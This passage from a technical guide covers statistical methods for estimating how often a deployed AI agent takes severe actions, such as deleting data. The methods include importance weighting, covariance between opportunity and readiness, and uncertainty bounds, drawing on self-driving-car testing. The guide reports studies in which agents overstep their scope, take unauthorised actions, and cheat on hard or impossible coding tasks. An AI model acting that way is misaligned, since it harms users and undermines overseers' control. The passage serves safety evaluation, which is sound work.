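The second line multiplies and divides by g(x), which turns the sum into an average over the suite. The ratio in brackets is the importance weight, w(x). In practice, testers record y = 1 for each test in which the agent takes the action and y = 0 for each of the others, and calculate

p ≈ (w₁y₁ + w₂y₂ + … + wₙyₙ) / n

Statisticians call this importance sampling. Each type makes up a third of the suite, so the weights are 0.9/(1/3) = 2.7 for plain clean-ups, 0.27 for hurried ones and 0.03 for blocked ones.

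(2 × 2.7 + 20 × 0.27 + 120 × 0.03) / 600 = 14.4/600 = 2.4%

The self-normalised version divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of tests:

p ≈ (w₁y₁ + … + wₙyₙ) / (w₁ + … + wₙ)

The self-normalised version needs only relative frequencies. A company that knows the three types occur in the ratio 90 to 9 to 1 can use those numbers as the weights and get 480/20,000, which is again 2.4%. The result always lies between 0% and 100%, whereas a few large weights can push the first version's estimate above 100%. But the self-normalised version has a small bias, which shrinks as the number of tests grows.

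### Situations missing from the suite

If a situation can never appear in the suite, g(x) is zero and the weight is undefined. The estimate is therefore valid only under the support condition, which requires the suite to have some chance of including every situation in which the agent might take the severe action in real work.

Suppose 5% of real opportunities belong to a fourth type, in which another agent wrongly says that the tables are safe to delete, and the agent deletes them 40% of the time. The true p is then 0.95 × 2.4% + 0.05 × 40% = 4.3%. The weighted estimate is still 2.4%, and the missing type can't be detected from the 600 results.

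Testers can find such gaps only by looking at real work. When reviewers sort recorded opportunities into types, they should also count the ones that fit none. If 5% fit none, p could range from 2.3% if the agent never deletes data in those cases to 7.3% if it always does.

### Extreme weights

Unequal weights make an estimate less precise, because the result depends mostly on the heavily weighted tests. The effective sample size is a rough measure of the loss:

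(w₁ + … + wₙ)² / (w₁² + … + wₙ²)

600² / [200 × (2.7² + 0.27² + 0.03²)] ≈ 244

By this measure, the 600 tests are equivalent to about 244 equally weighted ones. The formula ignores the test results, so it can mislead. The standard error is a better guide once the testers have rough failure rates. For each type, they calculate share² × rate × (1 − rate) / tests, then add these values and take the square root. The table compares four ways of dividing 600 tests.

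| Plain, hurried and blocked tests | Largest weight | Effective sample size | Standard error of p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 540, 54, 6 (natural frequency) | 1 | 600 | 0.57 points |
| 370, 127, 103 (half natural, half equal) | 1.5 | 444 | 0.53 points |
| 200, 200, 200 | 2.7 | 244 | 0.66 points |
| 6, 297, 297 | 90 | 7 | 3.7 points |

The second suite gives the most precise estimate, although the first has the larger effective sample size. In the equal suite, plain clean-up tests account for 91% of the squared error. The testers would therefore improve the estimate most by running more of them, even though they produce only one deletion per hundred tests.

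The last suite includes almost no ordinary cases, so its estimate depends heavily on chance. Its six plain tests have a 94% chance of producing no deletions. In that case, the estimate is 1.5% if the other types of test produce deletions at their usual rates. A single deletion among the six would raise it to 16.5%.

Trimming (capping the weights) reduces these jumps but biases the estimate. With a cap of 10, one deletion in a plain test adds 1.7 percentage points instead of 15. But plain clean-ups then count for only a ninth of their real share, and the estimate averages 1.6% instead of 2.4%. The self-normalised version is too high, averaging 8%, because the capped weights give hurried and blocked clean-ups too large a share of the total. Anyone who trims should report the estimate with and without the cap.

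A better remedy is to mix ordinary cases into the suite from the start, which is called defensive sampling. If testers draw a fraction λ of the suite at natural frequency, g(x) is at least λ × f(x), so no weight can exceed 1/λ. The largest possible weight is 2 if half the suite is drawn this way, and 10 if a tenth is. Defensive sampling also satisfies the support condition, because any situation that occurs in real work has some chance of being drawn.

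### Finding the natural shares

The arithmetic is easy once the company knows f(x), but invented scenarios do not come with a natural frequency. The most direct way to find one is to sort recorded opportunities into the same types as the tests. In the running example, reviewers should sort the 276 opportunities from the earlier log search together with the test scenarios, using the same written rules and without knowing which are which or what the agent did. A scenario that its author meant as plain may count as hurried under those rules.

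About 3 of the 276 would be blocked clean-ups. By the Wilson formula, the true share could be between 0.4% and 3.1%. The table shows how the estimate changes with that share if the other two types stay in the ratio 10 to 1.

| Blocked share of opportunities | p | Deletions a month |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.9% | 56 |
| 0.5% | 2.1% | 63 |
| 1% | 2.4% | 72 |
| 2% | 3.0% | 89 |
| 10% | 7.6% | 229 |

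Halving the share of the rarest type lowers p by about an eighth, and doubling it raises p by about a quarter. The range for that share from the logs, 0.4% to 3.1%, gives a p of 2.0% to 3.6%. That uncertainty is tolerable for most decisions, and the estimate is far better than the raw 23.7%.

Weights correct for how often each type occurs, but not for differences between the tests and the real cases within a type. If real hurried clean-ups involve a polite reminder and the tests involve threats of dismissal, the 10% rate is too high for real work. Narrower types reduce this problem but leave fewer recorded cases in each.

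A classifier can assign weights without fixed types. The company trains it on equal numbers of test scenarios and recorded opportunities, and it estimates the chance c that a given case came from deployment. With equal numbers, c = f(x)/[f(x) + g(x)], and therefore

c / (1 − c) = f(x)/g(x) = w(x)

A test that the classifier gives a 73% chance of being real gets a weight of 2.7, and one with a 3% chance gets a weight of 0.03. The classifier may learn to recognise tests by irrelevant details, such as invented company names, and almost every test would then get a weight near zero. The company should let it use only features that could plausibly affect the agent's choice, such as the number of failed attempts or the presence of a deadline. If it can still separate tests from real work almost perfectly, the two barely overlap, and the support condition probably fails.

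Before release, the company may have no logs. It can then ask people who know the work to estimate how many of 1,000 opportunities would be of each type, and calculate p at both ends of their range. If they put the blocked share between 0.1% and 10%, p is between 1.9% and 7.6%. The shares will also differ between customers. OpenAI has instead tried using a regression to predict production rates from results on adversarial prompts.

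### Accelerated testing of self-driving cars

Engineers who test self-driving cars face the same problem, and they have used importance weights for about a decade. Testing on ordinary roads takes a long time because crashes are rare. In the United States, drivers have a police-reported crash about once every 530,000 miles and a fatal one about once every 99 million, according to figures cited by Zhao, Lam and colleagues (2016) in *Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles Safety in Lane Change Scenarios*. They also point out that worst-case tests can find a car's weaknesses but cannot measure its real-world risk, because the tests ignore how likely the worst cases are.

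Their study concerned drivers who cut in too closely. To find the natural frequencies, the researchers used 403,581 lane changes recorded by instrumented cars in Michigan. They kept the 173,692 in which the car behind was closing on the one that cut in, and fitted probability curves to the gaps and the times to collision. They took the speeds straight from the recordings. They then skewed the two curves towards more dangerous cut-ins, choosing the skew with the cross-entropy method, which repeatedly runs a batch of simulations and shifts the curves towards the cases that ended badly. They ran a simulated car with automatic braking through the skewed cut-ins and weighted each bad outcome by the cut-in's natural probability divided by its probability under the skewed curves.

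To estimate how often the car came too close to the other vehicle, the researchers needed 364 skewed simulations to match the precision of 5,900 natural ones, so reweighting cut the number of simulations by a factor of 16. The number of miles fell by a factor of about 2,800, because the researchers also skipped the 7.6 miles of ordinary driving between one relevant lane change and the next. Skipping those miles is like testing an agent only where it has an opportunity to take the severe action. For crashes, which are rarer, the number of miles fell by a factor of about 11,700. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2016) cut test time by a factor of 300 to 100,000 in a related study of cars following one another, *Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles in Car-Following Maneuvers*.

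*Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2023) extended the method from single manoeuvres to continuous traffic. The simulated vehicles around the test car were trained to drive normally most of the time and to make a dangerous move at selected moments. In one experiment, the test car crashed in 0.32% of episodes in this hostile traffic, about 20,000 times the rate in natural traffic (about 16 in every 100 million episodes). After weighting, the rates for each type of crash matched those in natural traffic, within the precision of the experiment. The method needed about 91,000 episodes on average, compared with 190 million in natural traffic.

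When the researchers trained the surrounding vehicles only on the traffic those vehicles were currently generating, crashes became more frequent during training, but the final weighted estimate was too low.

Cars are an easier case than agents because a few numbers describe a cut-in, and engineers can calculate how likely each combination is. An agent's situation is a long text with files and tools attached, and nobody can calculate its natural probability. A sampling rule in Yang, Xu and colleagues' *Intelligent Resilience Testing for Decision-Making Agents with Dual-Mode Surrogate Adaptation* (2025) offers a way around this. With a chosen probability ε, the tester takes a natural case at random. Otherwise, the tester keeps drawing natural cases until a prediction model rates one as likely to cause a failure. The weights then follow from the rule itself:

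- **Cases not rated as likely to fail:** w = 1/ε
- **Cases rated as likely to fail:** w = 1 / [ε + (1 − ε)/s], where s is the share of natural cases with that rating

A company could apply this rule to its recorded opportunities and replay the ones it draws. If ε is 20% and the model flags 1% of opportunities as dangerous, each replay from that 1% gets a weight of about 0.012, and every other replay gets a weight of 5. About four-fifths of the replays would come from the flagged 1%. The researchers warn that predictions learned from one system often transfer poorly to another. Under this rule, poor predictions waste tests but do not bias the estimate, because every natural case can still be drawn.

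### Reweighting the inputs of language models

*Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) is the closest equivalent for language models. It varied the names and numbers in school mathematics problems to produce about 100,000 versions of each, and estimated how often small models got them wrong. The failures were highly concentrated. For example, in one problem about juggling balls, about 82% of one model's failures involved the fraction 2/7.

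The researchers used the cross-entropy method to learn which versions caused failures. They sampled those versions more often, mixed in 10% to 50% of ordinary ones, and weighted the results. In the best case, this took 156 times fewer runs than ordinary sampling for the same precision. Most gains were much smaller, though usually more than twofold, and there was no gain in a few settings.

The best result also depended on sampling 16 answers to each problem and taking a majority vote, which removes random slips and leaves the systematic errors. With 4 votes instead of 16, the gain on the same problem fell from 156-fold to almost nothing. Deployed agents usually act on a single answer, so an evaluator should expect gains nearer the lower end. Kim and colleagues also didn't have to estimate the natural frequencies, because they defined every version of a problem as equally likely.

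*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) uses multilevel splitting instead of calculating the probability of each input. Multilevel splitting breaks a rare event into a series of more common steps. For example, if one case in ten passes the first of six thresholds, and one in ten of those that pass each threshold also passes the next, the chance of passing all six is one in a million. The method works on a model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally as it processes text. It replaces their true distribution with a fitted one, so the accuracy of the estimate depends on how good the fit is.

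### Reweighting outputs within one situation

Several other papers from 2026 keep the prompt fixed and reweight the model's possible outputs. This estimates p(x), the chance of failure in one situation, but not f(x), how often that situation occurs.

Yang and colleagues, discussed in the first section, sample from a model after altering its parameters, the numbers it learned in training. They weight each output by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. That weight is the product of one such ratio for each token (a word or part of a word). If the original model is 1.1 times as likely as the altered one to produce each token, the weight is 1.1⁵⁰ ≈ 117 for an output of 50 tokens and more than 10⁴¹ for one of 1,000.

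Their tests were correspondingly short, with outputs of at most 50 tokens. A typical event was the appearance of one particular token. For events with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 10 million, the smaller model needed only 128 samples per estimate after training. On average, 95% of the estimates were within a factor of about 15 of the true value. Events that required three particular words were harder. For these, the method reduced computation by at most a factor of 35, and for the most common combinations, training used more computation than it saved. The researchers also warn that the effective sample size can look adequate even when the altered model has missed some of the ways an event can happen.

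The altered model should stay close to the original to keep the weights moderate. Angell and colleagues steer a model's activations towards harmful answers, and sometimes switch back to the original model after the first few tokens so that later tokens don't change the weight.

Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, studied models that had been trained to write more secure code. They reversed the effect of that training, then went further in the same direction until insecure code became common. They then estimated the original failure rate in two ways, by weighting the failures they had sampled and by extrapolating from how quickly the failure rate changed as they altered the model. Of 41 extrapolated estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of the rate from direct counting.

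Weighting worked well only when the altered model made the same mistakes as the original. On longer coding tasks where at least 90% of the original's failures also appeared in the altered model's sample, the weighted estimates were within a factor of about 1.4 of the directly counted rate. In one task where none appeared, the estimate was 77 times too low. In another, a single rare failure with a large weight made the estimate 11 times too high. This is the support condition again. The researchers could check it only because they had also counted failures directly, which the method is meant to avoid.

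*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) estimates the frequency of rare events using only the original model. The researchers pause the model at intervals, copy the partial answers that seem to be heading towards the rare event, and drop some of the others. The copies share the weight of the answer they replace, so if a partial answer with a weight of 0.10 becomes five copies, each has a weight of 0.02. The estimate is unbiased however the researchers choose which answers to copy, though a poor choice makes it less precise. Testers could try something similar with an agent by saving a copy of its test environment partway through an episode and running several continuations from there.

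These methods are most useful when a common situation has a very low failure rate. If the agent deleted data in 1 in 100,000 plain clean-ups rather than 1 in 100, a few hundred ordinary tests would probably find no deletions. A company with full access to the model could then use one of these methods.

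## When multiplying two averages gives the wrong answer

A company can measure the average q and the average p correctly and still get the wrong incident rate by multiplying them. This happens when the agent is more likely to take the severe action, when it has the chance, in the kinds of work where chances arise most often. Suppose the company in the running example has two kinds of episode. In 90% of episodes, the agent does routine coding with narrow permissions. In the other 10%, it maintains live systems with broad permissions and loosely worded instructions.

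| Work | Episodes a month | q | p | Opportunities a month | Deletions a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 9,000,000 | 0.0001 | 1% | 900 | 9 |
| Live systems | 1,000,000 | 0.0021 | 16% | 2,100 | 336 |
| All | 10,000,000 | | | 3,000 | 345 |

The averages over all episodes are the same as before:

average q = 0.9 × 0.0001 + 0.1 × 0.0021 = 0.0003

average p = 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 16% = 2.5%

Multiplying the two averages still gives 7.5 in a million, or 75 deletions a month. The true rate is 34.5 in a million, or 345 a month, and almost all the deletions happen in a tenth of the episodes.

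### The covariance term

Write q̄ and p̄ for the averages over episodes. In any one kind of work, q = q̄ + a and p = p̄ + b, where a and b are the differences from the average. Multiplying out gives

q × p = q̄ × p̄ + q̄ × b + p̄ × a + a × b

Over all episodes, a and b each average zero, so the two middle terms disappear:

average of q × p = q̄ × p̄ + average of a × b

The last term is the covariance of q and p. It is positive if p tends to be high where q is high, and negative if p tends to be low there. In the example it is

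0.9 × (−0.0002) × (−0.015) + 0.1 × 0.0018 × 0.135 = 0.000027

Adding this 27 in a million to the 7.5 gives the true 34.5.

A negative covariance makes the simple product too high. If p were 2.75% in routine work and 0.25% on live systems, its average over episodes would still be 2.5%. But the agent would delete data about 25 times a month in routine work and 5 times on live systems, for a total of 30, while the simple product would give 75.

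Software engineers met the same problem when they tried to make programs more reliable by having separate teams write versions of the same program and taking a majority vote on the output. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) recounts how Eckhardt and Lee showed that engineers can't assume the versions fail independently. Some inputs are hard for every team, so they can cause several versions to fail together.

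### Averaging p over opportunities

The formula q × p is still correct, because p is a share of only the episodes that contain an opportunity. Here that share is 345/3,000 = 11.5%, and 0.0003 × 0.115 is 34.5 in a million. The 2.5% is an average over all episodes, so routine work has a weight of 90% in it, although routine work supplies only 30% of the opportunities.

Testers can easily end up with the wrong average. Suppose they pick 200 recorded episodes at random and add an ambiguous clean-up to each. About 180 will be routine work, and the testers should expect 5 deletions, as in the running example. The table compares this with two other ways of choosing the settings.

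| How testers choose 200 settings | Routine | Live systems | Expected deletions | Measured p | Predicted deletions a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to episodes | 180 | 20 | 5 | 2.5% | 75 |
| Half from each kind of work | 100 | 100 | 17 | 8.5% | 255 |
| In proportion to opportunities | 60 | 140 | 23 | 11.5% | 345 |

Only the last choice gives the right answer without correction. Importance weights can correct the other two, but only if they are based on each kind of work's share of opportunities. Regenerating answers in ordinary traffic also avoids the problem. Williams and colleagues sample user turns uniformly from recent conversations, so the share of regenerated answers that show misbehavior already includes the covariance.

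### Why chances and readiness may rise together

Broad permissions may come with vague instructions. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* varied the wording of instructions for 69 server-administration tasks. When agents went ahead, they acted on the wrong target in 9.6% of runs if the instruction identified it exactly, and in 75.1% if the wording was vaguest. Agents also exceeded the necessary scope in 60% to 77% of runs on shared controls of running systems, such as traffic routing, compared with 14% to 38% elsewhere. If a company gives its vaguest instructions to the agents with the widest access, the covariance between how often the chance arises and how often agents take it could be large.

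Evidence is mixed on whether real work combines the two. In the coding sessions that Tang and colleagues studied, violations of a developer's explicit constraints made up 49% of breakdowns at the command line and 32% in code editors. Damage at the command line also spread further, into the wider project and outside systems. But vague instructions caused a larger share of the breakdowns in code editors, where the damage mostly stayed within the task.

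Missing rules and permissive set-ups can have a similar effect. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) reports that Claude Code took out-of-scope actions in 17.1% of runs when the prompt didn't state what the user had authorised, and in none of the matched runs when it did. According to a review of the same study in *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), agents with permissive set-ups took unrequested actions substantially more often than one that asks before continuing. A permissive set-up is also likely to give an agent more chances to take such actions.

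Longer tasks raise both q and p, even if the agent's character never changes. A longer episode is more likely to contain an opportunity, which raises q, and more likely to contain several points where the agent could delete data, which raises p.

The agent may also become less careful as a task goes on. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026) ran 180 scenarios twice, with limits of four and ten turns. In its category for long-horizon instability, the unsafe rate rose from 62.9% to 80.0%, though a simulated attacker led the conversations and had more attempts in the longer ones. One possible cause, according to *The Horizon Gap* (2026), is that the agent loses safety rules when software shortens its history, as in Ying and colleagues' second experiment. But length doesn't always make agents less safe. *When Refusals Fail* (2025) found that longer inputs made some models refuse more requests and others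 fewer.

Impossible or failing tasks are a third likely cause. In the running example, a failed update creates the opportunity and may also make the agent more likely to try a drastic fix. Williams and colleagues note that unexpected tool failures often induce misalignment. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) tested five models on three puzzle games at five difficulty levels, and cheating increased with difficulty in most combinations of model and game. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) found that more models tended to attempt cheating on harder coding tasks.

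*Breaking Bad* (Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) looked for a cause inside the models, using everyday stories to find a pattern of internal activity that corresponds to things going badly. On difficult or impossible coding tasks, this pattern grew stronger over the turns before a model cheated, and weakening it moderately made Qwen3.6-27B cheat less. In another model, GPT-OSS-20B, the pattern did not distinguish cheating from honest failure. Cheating on a puzzle or a coding test is also much less serious than destroying data, so these studies are better evidence for the direction of the link than for its size.

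### Why they may move in opposite directions

Many software practitioners say they watch agents more closely when mistakes would do more harm. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 practitioners and surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered questions about permissions, 76.6% said they check requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges more carefully, and 70.1% said they pay closer attention when the work is important or risky. Agents may also become more cautious. Anthropic found that Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest.

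Supervision lowers p only if it changes what the agent attempts, for example when a supervisor sets limits in advance or redirects the agent partway through. A person who only rejects the final command doesn't change p, and neither does the filter in the running example.

Supervision can also become lax over time. In the same survey, 33.6% said they had become less careful about permission requests, and one interviewee described skipping review entirely to meet a three-hour deadline. Salerno and colleagues also cite an experiment in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of agent actions and explicitly approved most of the actions that went too far. Among Claude Code users, Anthropic found that newcomers let the agent run without manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while people with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. But the experienced users also interrupted the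 agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newcomers.

Anthropic also scored groups of similar agent actions for risk and autonomy, and described the region where both were high as "sparsely populated but not empty". This suggests that people usually give agents less autonomy when the stakes are high. But a small share of the work can still account for most of the severe actions, as the live-systems work does in the example.

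The evidence for a positive link is somewhat stronger overall. It comes mainly from how agents behaved in tests, while much of the evidence for a negative link comes from what people say about their own supervision. A company that has not measured the link should assume that multiplying the two averages may give too low an estimate.

### Splitting into groups

The remedy is to divide the work into groups, multiply q by p within each group, weight each product by the group's share of episodes, and add the results:

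0.9 × 0.0001 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.0021 × 0.16 = 0.0000345

This is exact if q and p are unrelated within each group. The groups should be based on features that could affect both q and p, such as the breadth of the agent's permissions, the vagueness of its instructions and the length of the task. A feature that changes only p creates no covariance, however large its effect. The features should also be observable before the agent acts, since grouping episodes by outcome would bring back hindsight bias.

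Published tests suggest some useful divisions. Lim and Neo (2026), in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, cut 100 real coding sessions partway through and had another model steer each one towards a chosen situation. They tested three agent models in three situations:

| Situation | Overstepped, per 100 sessions (lowest to highest model) |
|---|---|
| A colleague's login details are within reach | 1 to 6 |
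| The user only asks questions, and the agent could change files | 6 to 31 |
| A file the task requires is locked against changes | 87 to 94 |

The rates varied much more between situations than between models. An explicit rule against changing locked files cut the last rate to zero for two models and to 13 for the third, Kimi K3, so episodes with and without such a rule belong in separate groups. The first rate probably underestimates p, because in some sessions the agent never came across the login details.

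The agent framework, the software that connects a model to its tools, may matter as well. *SNARE* (2026) tested four frameworks with five models and found that the framework accounted for 56.1% of the variation in how often agents took unauthorised actions. The kind of task matters even when the misconduct is similar. *BAITBENCH* (2026), which planted shortcuts in machine-learning tasks, reports an average cheating rate of 57.1%, but rates for different families of task ranged from 16.3% to 82.5%.

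Finer groups leave fewer trials in each. If the company runs 100 tests for each kind of work and sees 1 deletion in routine work and 16 on live systems, the 95% intervals are 0.2% to 5.4% for routine work and 10% to 24% for live systems. If it instead divides 200 tests among 20 groups, each group gets only 10. A group with no deletions could then have a p as high as 26%, because at that rate 10 tests would still produce no deletions about 5% of the time ((1 − 0.26)^10 ≈ 0.05). The 276 opportunities from the earlier log search would also be split into about 14 per group, making the estimates of q less precise. A hierarchical model can help by pulling the estimates for small groups towards the overall average.

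It is usually best to start with a few broad groups, chosen before anyone sees the results. Most of the tests should go to the groups where most of the deletions are expected. If the company knows the number of opportunities, dividing 200 tests equally between the two kinds of work gives a standard error of about 78 deletions a month. Running 180 of them on live systems reduces it to about 61, while running 180 on routine work raises it to about 172. The company can then try splitting the group that contributes the most deletions. If the estimated total changes by less than its uncertainty, the data can't justify a finer division, although some covariance may remain within the groups.

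### Limiting the error without groups

Sometimes a company can't match the two factors group by group. For example, its logs may show how much q varies between customers, and its tests may show how much p varies between settings, while privacy rules prevent it from linking the settings to customers. It can still limit the error, because a covariance can never be larger in size than the product of the two standard deviations:

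|covariance| ≤ SD(q) × SD(p)

The standard deviation measures how far values typically lie from their average. Both standard deviations must weight each kind of work by its share of episodes, as the averages do. In the example, SD(q) is 0.0006 and SD(p) is 4.5 percentage points, so the covariance is at most 27 in a million in either direction. The true rate therefore lies between zero and 34.5 in a million, or 0 to 345 deletions a month. The example reaches the upper limit because it has only two groups and the one with the higher q also has the higher p, which makes q and p perfectly correlated. With a correlation of 0.5 and the same standard deviations, the total would be 75 + 0.5 × 270 = 210 deletions a month.

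A second limit requires only the lowest and highest plausible values of p, because the average of p must lie between them however the opportunities are distributed. If p is between 1% and 16% in every kind of work, 3,000 opportunities produce between 30 and 480 deletions. Applying both limits narrows the range to between 30 and 345.

The second limit works even if the mix of test scenarios is arbitrary, but it is useful only when p varies moderately. If p ranged from 1% to 94%, as the rates did in Lim and Neo's tests, 3,000 opportunities could lead to anywhere from 30 to 2,820 deletions. The company would have to find out which situations its agents meet before it could base any decision on the estimate.

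## Stating the uncertainty of the product

The estimate of 75 deletions a month rests on only 12 opportunities and 5 deletions. Such small counts vary a lot by chance, so the company should state a range as well. Errors in a product multiply, and taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition:

ln(q × p) = ln q + ln p

If the errors in q and p are independent, the squared standard error of log(qp) is the sum of the squared standard errors of log q and log p. The standard error of log q is roughly the relative error of q, which is its standard error divided by the estimate, and the same holds for p.

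relative error of q: 1/√12 = 0.29

relative error of p: √(0.975/5) = 0.44

combined: √(0.29² + 0.44²) = 0.53

A 95% range extends 1.96 standard errors each way on the log scale, and e^(1.96 × 0.53) is about 2.8. Dividing and multiplying 75 by this factor gives a range of about 27 to 211 deletions a month. A symmetric range of 75 ± 78 would include negative numbers.

The calculation treats the 200 tests as independent. If they gave only as much information as 40 independent tests, as in the earlier example of ten scenarios run 20 times each, the factor would be roughly 7.5 instead of 2.8. The range describes the long-run average, and the count in a single month varies more, especially if the same chance arises for many agents at once.

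### Where to spend the next test budget

The squared errors are 0.195 for p and 0.083 for q, so p contributes 70% of the total. The table shows how more data would change the uncertainty if the rates stayed the same. The log search is the earlier one that found 276 opportunities, and its relative error is about 0.07.

| Data | Factor each way | Deletions a month |
|---|---|---|
| 40,000 logs, 200 tests | 2.8 | 27 to 211 |
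| 80,000 logs, 200 tests | 2.6 | 29 to 195 |
| 40,000 logs, 400 tests | 2.3 | 33 to 173 |
| 40,000 logs, 800 tests | 2.0 | 37 to 153 |
| Log search, 200 tests | 2.4 | 31 to 180 |
| Log search, 800 tests | 1.6 | 48 to 118 |

The company can divide each squared error by the money already spent on reducing it, and the next dollar will help more where the result is larger. If reading a log costs 50 cents, the company has spent $20,000 on reading logs to estimate q and $300 on tests to estimate p. The next dollar spent on tests then reduces the total squared error about 156 times as much as a dollar spent on reading random logs. Tests remain the better purchase until the company has run about 2,500 in total, provided they use new scenarios.

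Murray and colleagues similarly calculated how much each risk factor in their cyberattack models contributed to the uncertainty of the total at three levels of AI capability.

### Simulating the product

The log formula is only approximate for small counts, and it fails when a count is zero. Simulation handles both cases, as well as trees with many branches:

1. Draw a value of q from a distribution that fits the data. For 12 opportunities in 40,000 episodes, a beta distribution with parameters 12.5 and 39,988.5 is a reasonable choice.
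2. Draw a value of p in the same way. For 5 deletions in 200 tests, the parameters are 5.5 and 195.5.
3. Multiply the two values by each other and by 10 million episodes, and record the result.
4. Repeat this 100,000 times and sort the results. The middle 95% of them form the range.

The result is a median of about 77 deletions a month, a mean of 86 and a range of about 25 to 195. More repetitions make these figures more stable, but only more data can narrow the range.

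The extra halves in the parameters come from the Jeffreys prior. A prior is an assumption about which values are plausible before any data arrive, and this one has the same effect as adding half a deletion and half a clean test to the results.

### When a count is zero

If the agent deletes nothing in 200 tests, the observed rate and the product are both zero. Reliability engineers have long rejected an estimate of zero as a basis for cautious decisions, according to *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026). Resampling the test results gives zero again, because none of the 200 tests included a deletion. In *Lower System Reliability Bounds from Binary Failure Data Using Bootstrapping*, Leemis therefore uses a beta prior for any component that never failed in testing.

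The choice of prior then largely determines the answer. The table assumes exactly 3,000 opportunities a month.

| Prior | Equivalent to adding | Mean after 0 deletions in 200 | 95% upper limit after 0 | Mean after 5 deletions in 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 1 deletion in 2 tests | 15 | 44 | 89 |
| Jeffreys | 0.5 in 1 | 7.5 | 29 | 82 |
| Weighted towards zero | 0.1 in 1 | 1.5 | 9 | 76 |

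The three priors give nearly the same estimate after five deletions. If there were no deletions, their means differ by a factor of ten, so the company should report the results under more than one prior. It could also base the prior on tests of the previous model, if it can defend the assumption that the two models are similar.

The strength of a clean record as evidence also depends on the rates being compared. Kaur (2026) measures this in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* by comparing how likely the record is under two possible rates. 200 clean tests favour a p of 1.25% over one of 2.5% by about 13 to 1. They favour 0.05% over 0.1% by only 1.1 to 1, and it would take about 4,600 clean tests to reach 10 to 1 for that pair.

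### Multiplying two upper limits

With the relative errors above, the 95% upper limit for the product of q and p is 179 deletions a month. Multiplying the separate 95% upper limits for q and p, which are 1.61 and 2.07 times the estimates, gives 250. This is too high because the two estimates are unlikely to both be far too low. The true rate has only about a 1% chance of exceeding 250.

*A Note on Compounded Conservatism* (Bogen, 1994) describes this effect for risks with any number of factors. With five equally uncertain factors, the true rate would exceed the product of their 95% limits only about once in 8,500 cases. Multiplied limits aren't always this cautious. If the errors in q and p always moved together, 250 would be a true 95% limit. Under the least favourable dependence between the errors, the product of two 95% limits is guaranteed to hold only 90% of the time.

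The difference is also large when both counts are zero. By the rule of three, no opportunities in 40,000 logs and no deletions in 200 tests give separate limits of 3/40,000 and 3/200, or 11 deletions a month when multiplied. A joint limit asks which pairs of q and p would leave at least a 5% chance of seeing both clean records:

40,000 × q + 200 × p ≤ 3

The product is largest when each term is 1.5, which gives q = 0.0000375, p = 0.75% and 2.8 deletions a month.

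*Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) applies this reasoning to a published test of a four-step task, in which two Gemini models each failed all ten attempts at every step. Multiplying the separate 97.5% upper limits for the four steps would give an upper limit of 1 in 110 on a model's chance of completing the task in one try, whereas the joint limit is about 1 in 16,600.

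The joint limit depends on the strong assumption that success at one step doesn't make success at the next more likely than the next step's own tests suggest. If a hidden condition makes all four steps succeed whenever it is present, the 40 failures rule out only a chance above about 9%. Bishop and Povyakalo (2020), in *A conservative confidence bound for the probability of failure on demand*, derived a limit for software that allows for this kind of dependence. An estimator who multiplies several branches with zero counts should report the joint limit both with and without the assumption.

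### When the same error enters twice

The errors in two factors are not independent if both factors rely on the same uncertain number. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's guidance on uncertainty, NUREG-1855, illustrates this with data from Apostolakis and Kaplan (1981). Two valves sit in parallel, and the system fails if neither opens. Engineers estimate both failure probabilities from the same records, so if the estimate is too low for one valve, it is too low for the other. Let X be the unknown failure probability they share. The mean chance that both fail is

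mean of X² = (mean of X)² + variance of X

The mean of X is 0.0015, and squaring it gives 2.3 in a million. The mean of X² is 6.0 in a million, so treating the two probabilities as independent makes the product's mean 2.7 times too low and its variance about 50 times too low.

The same thing happens if a company installs two filters of the same kind and estimates their failure rate from one small trial, in which a filter missed 2 of 10 deletions. Squaring 20% gives an estimate of 3 of the 75 monthly deletions getting past both filters. Allowing for uncertainty in the 20% raises the mean to 4.2, even if the filters otherwise fail independently. A simulation should draw the shared failure rate once in each repetition and use it for both filters.

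A shared grader can link q and p in this way. If one language model labels production data in both the logs and the tests, and it wrongly includes test copies, q and p will both be too high. A shared definition can have the opposite effect, since a looser definition of an opportunity raises q and lowers p. The table adds a relative error of 0.3 to each factor.

| How the added errors are related | Factor each way | Deletions a month |
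|---|---|---|
| They cancel | 2.8 | 27 to 211 |
| They are independent | 3.8 | 20 to 283 |
| They move together | 4.8 | 16 to 359 |

This link between errors is separate from the covariance in the previous section, which concerned real differences between kinds of work, and both can affect the same estimate.

### Errors that more data will not shrink

Running more tests reduces sampling error but not systematic error. *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration* (2026) shows that when a language model is used as a judge, the error due to its bias stays the same however many trials are run. The false alarms of the grader described earlier raised the estimate of p from 2.5% to 3.5%. With 20,000 tests, that grader would produce a 95% interval of 3.2% to 3.7%, which is narrow but excludes the true value.

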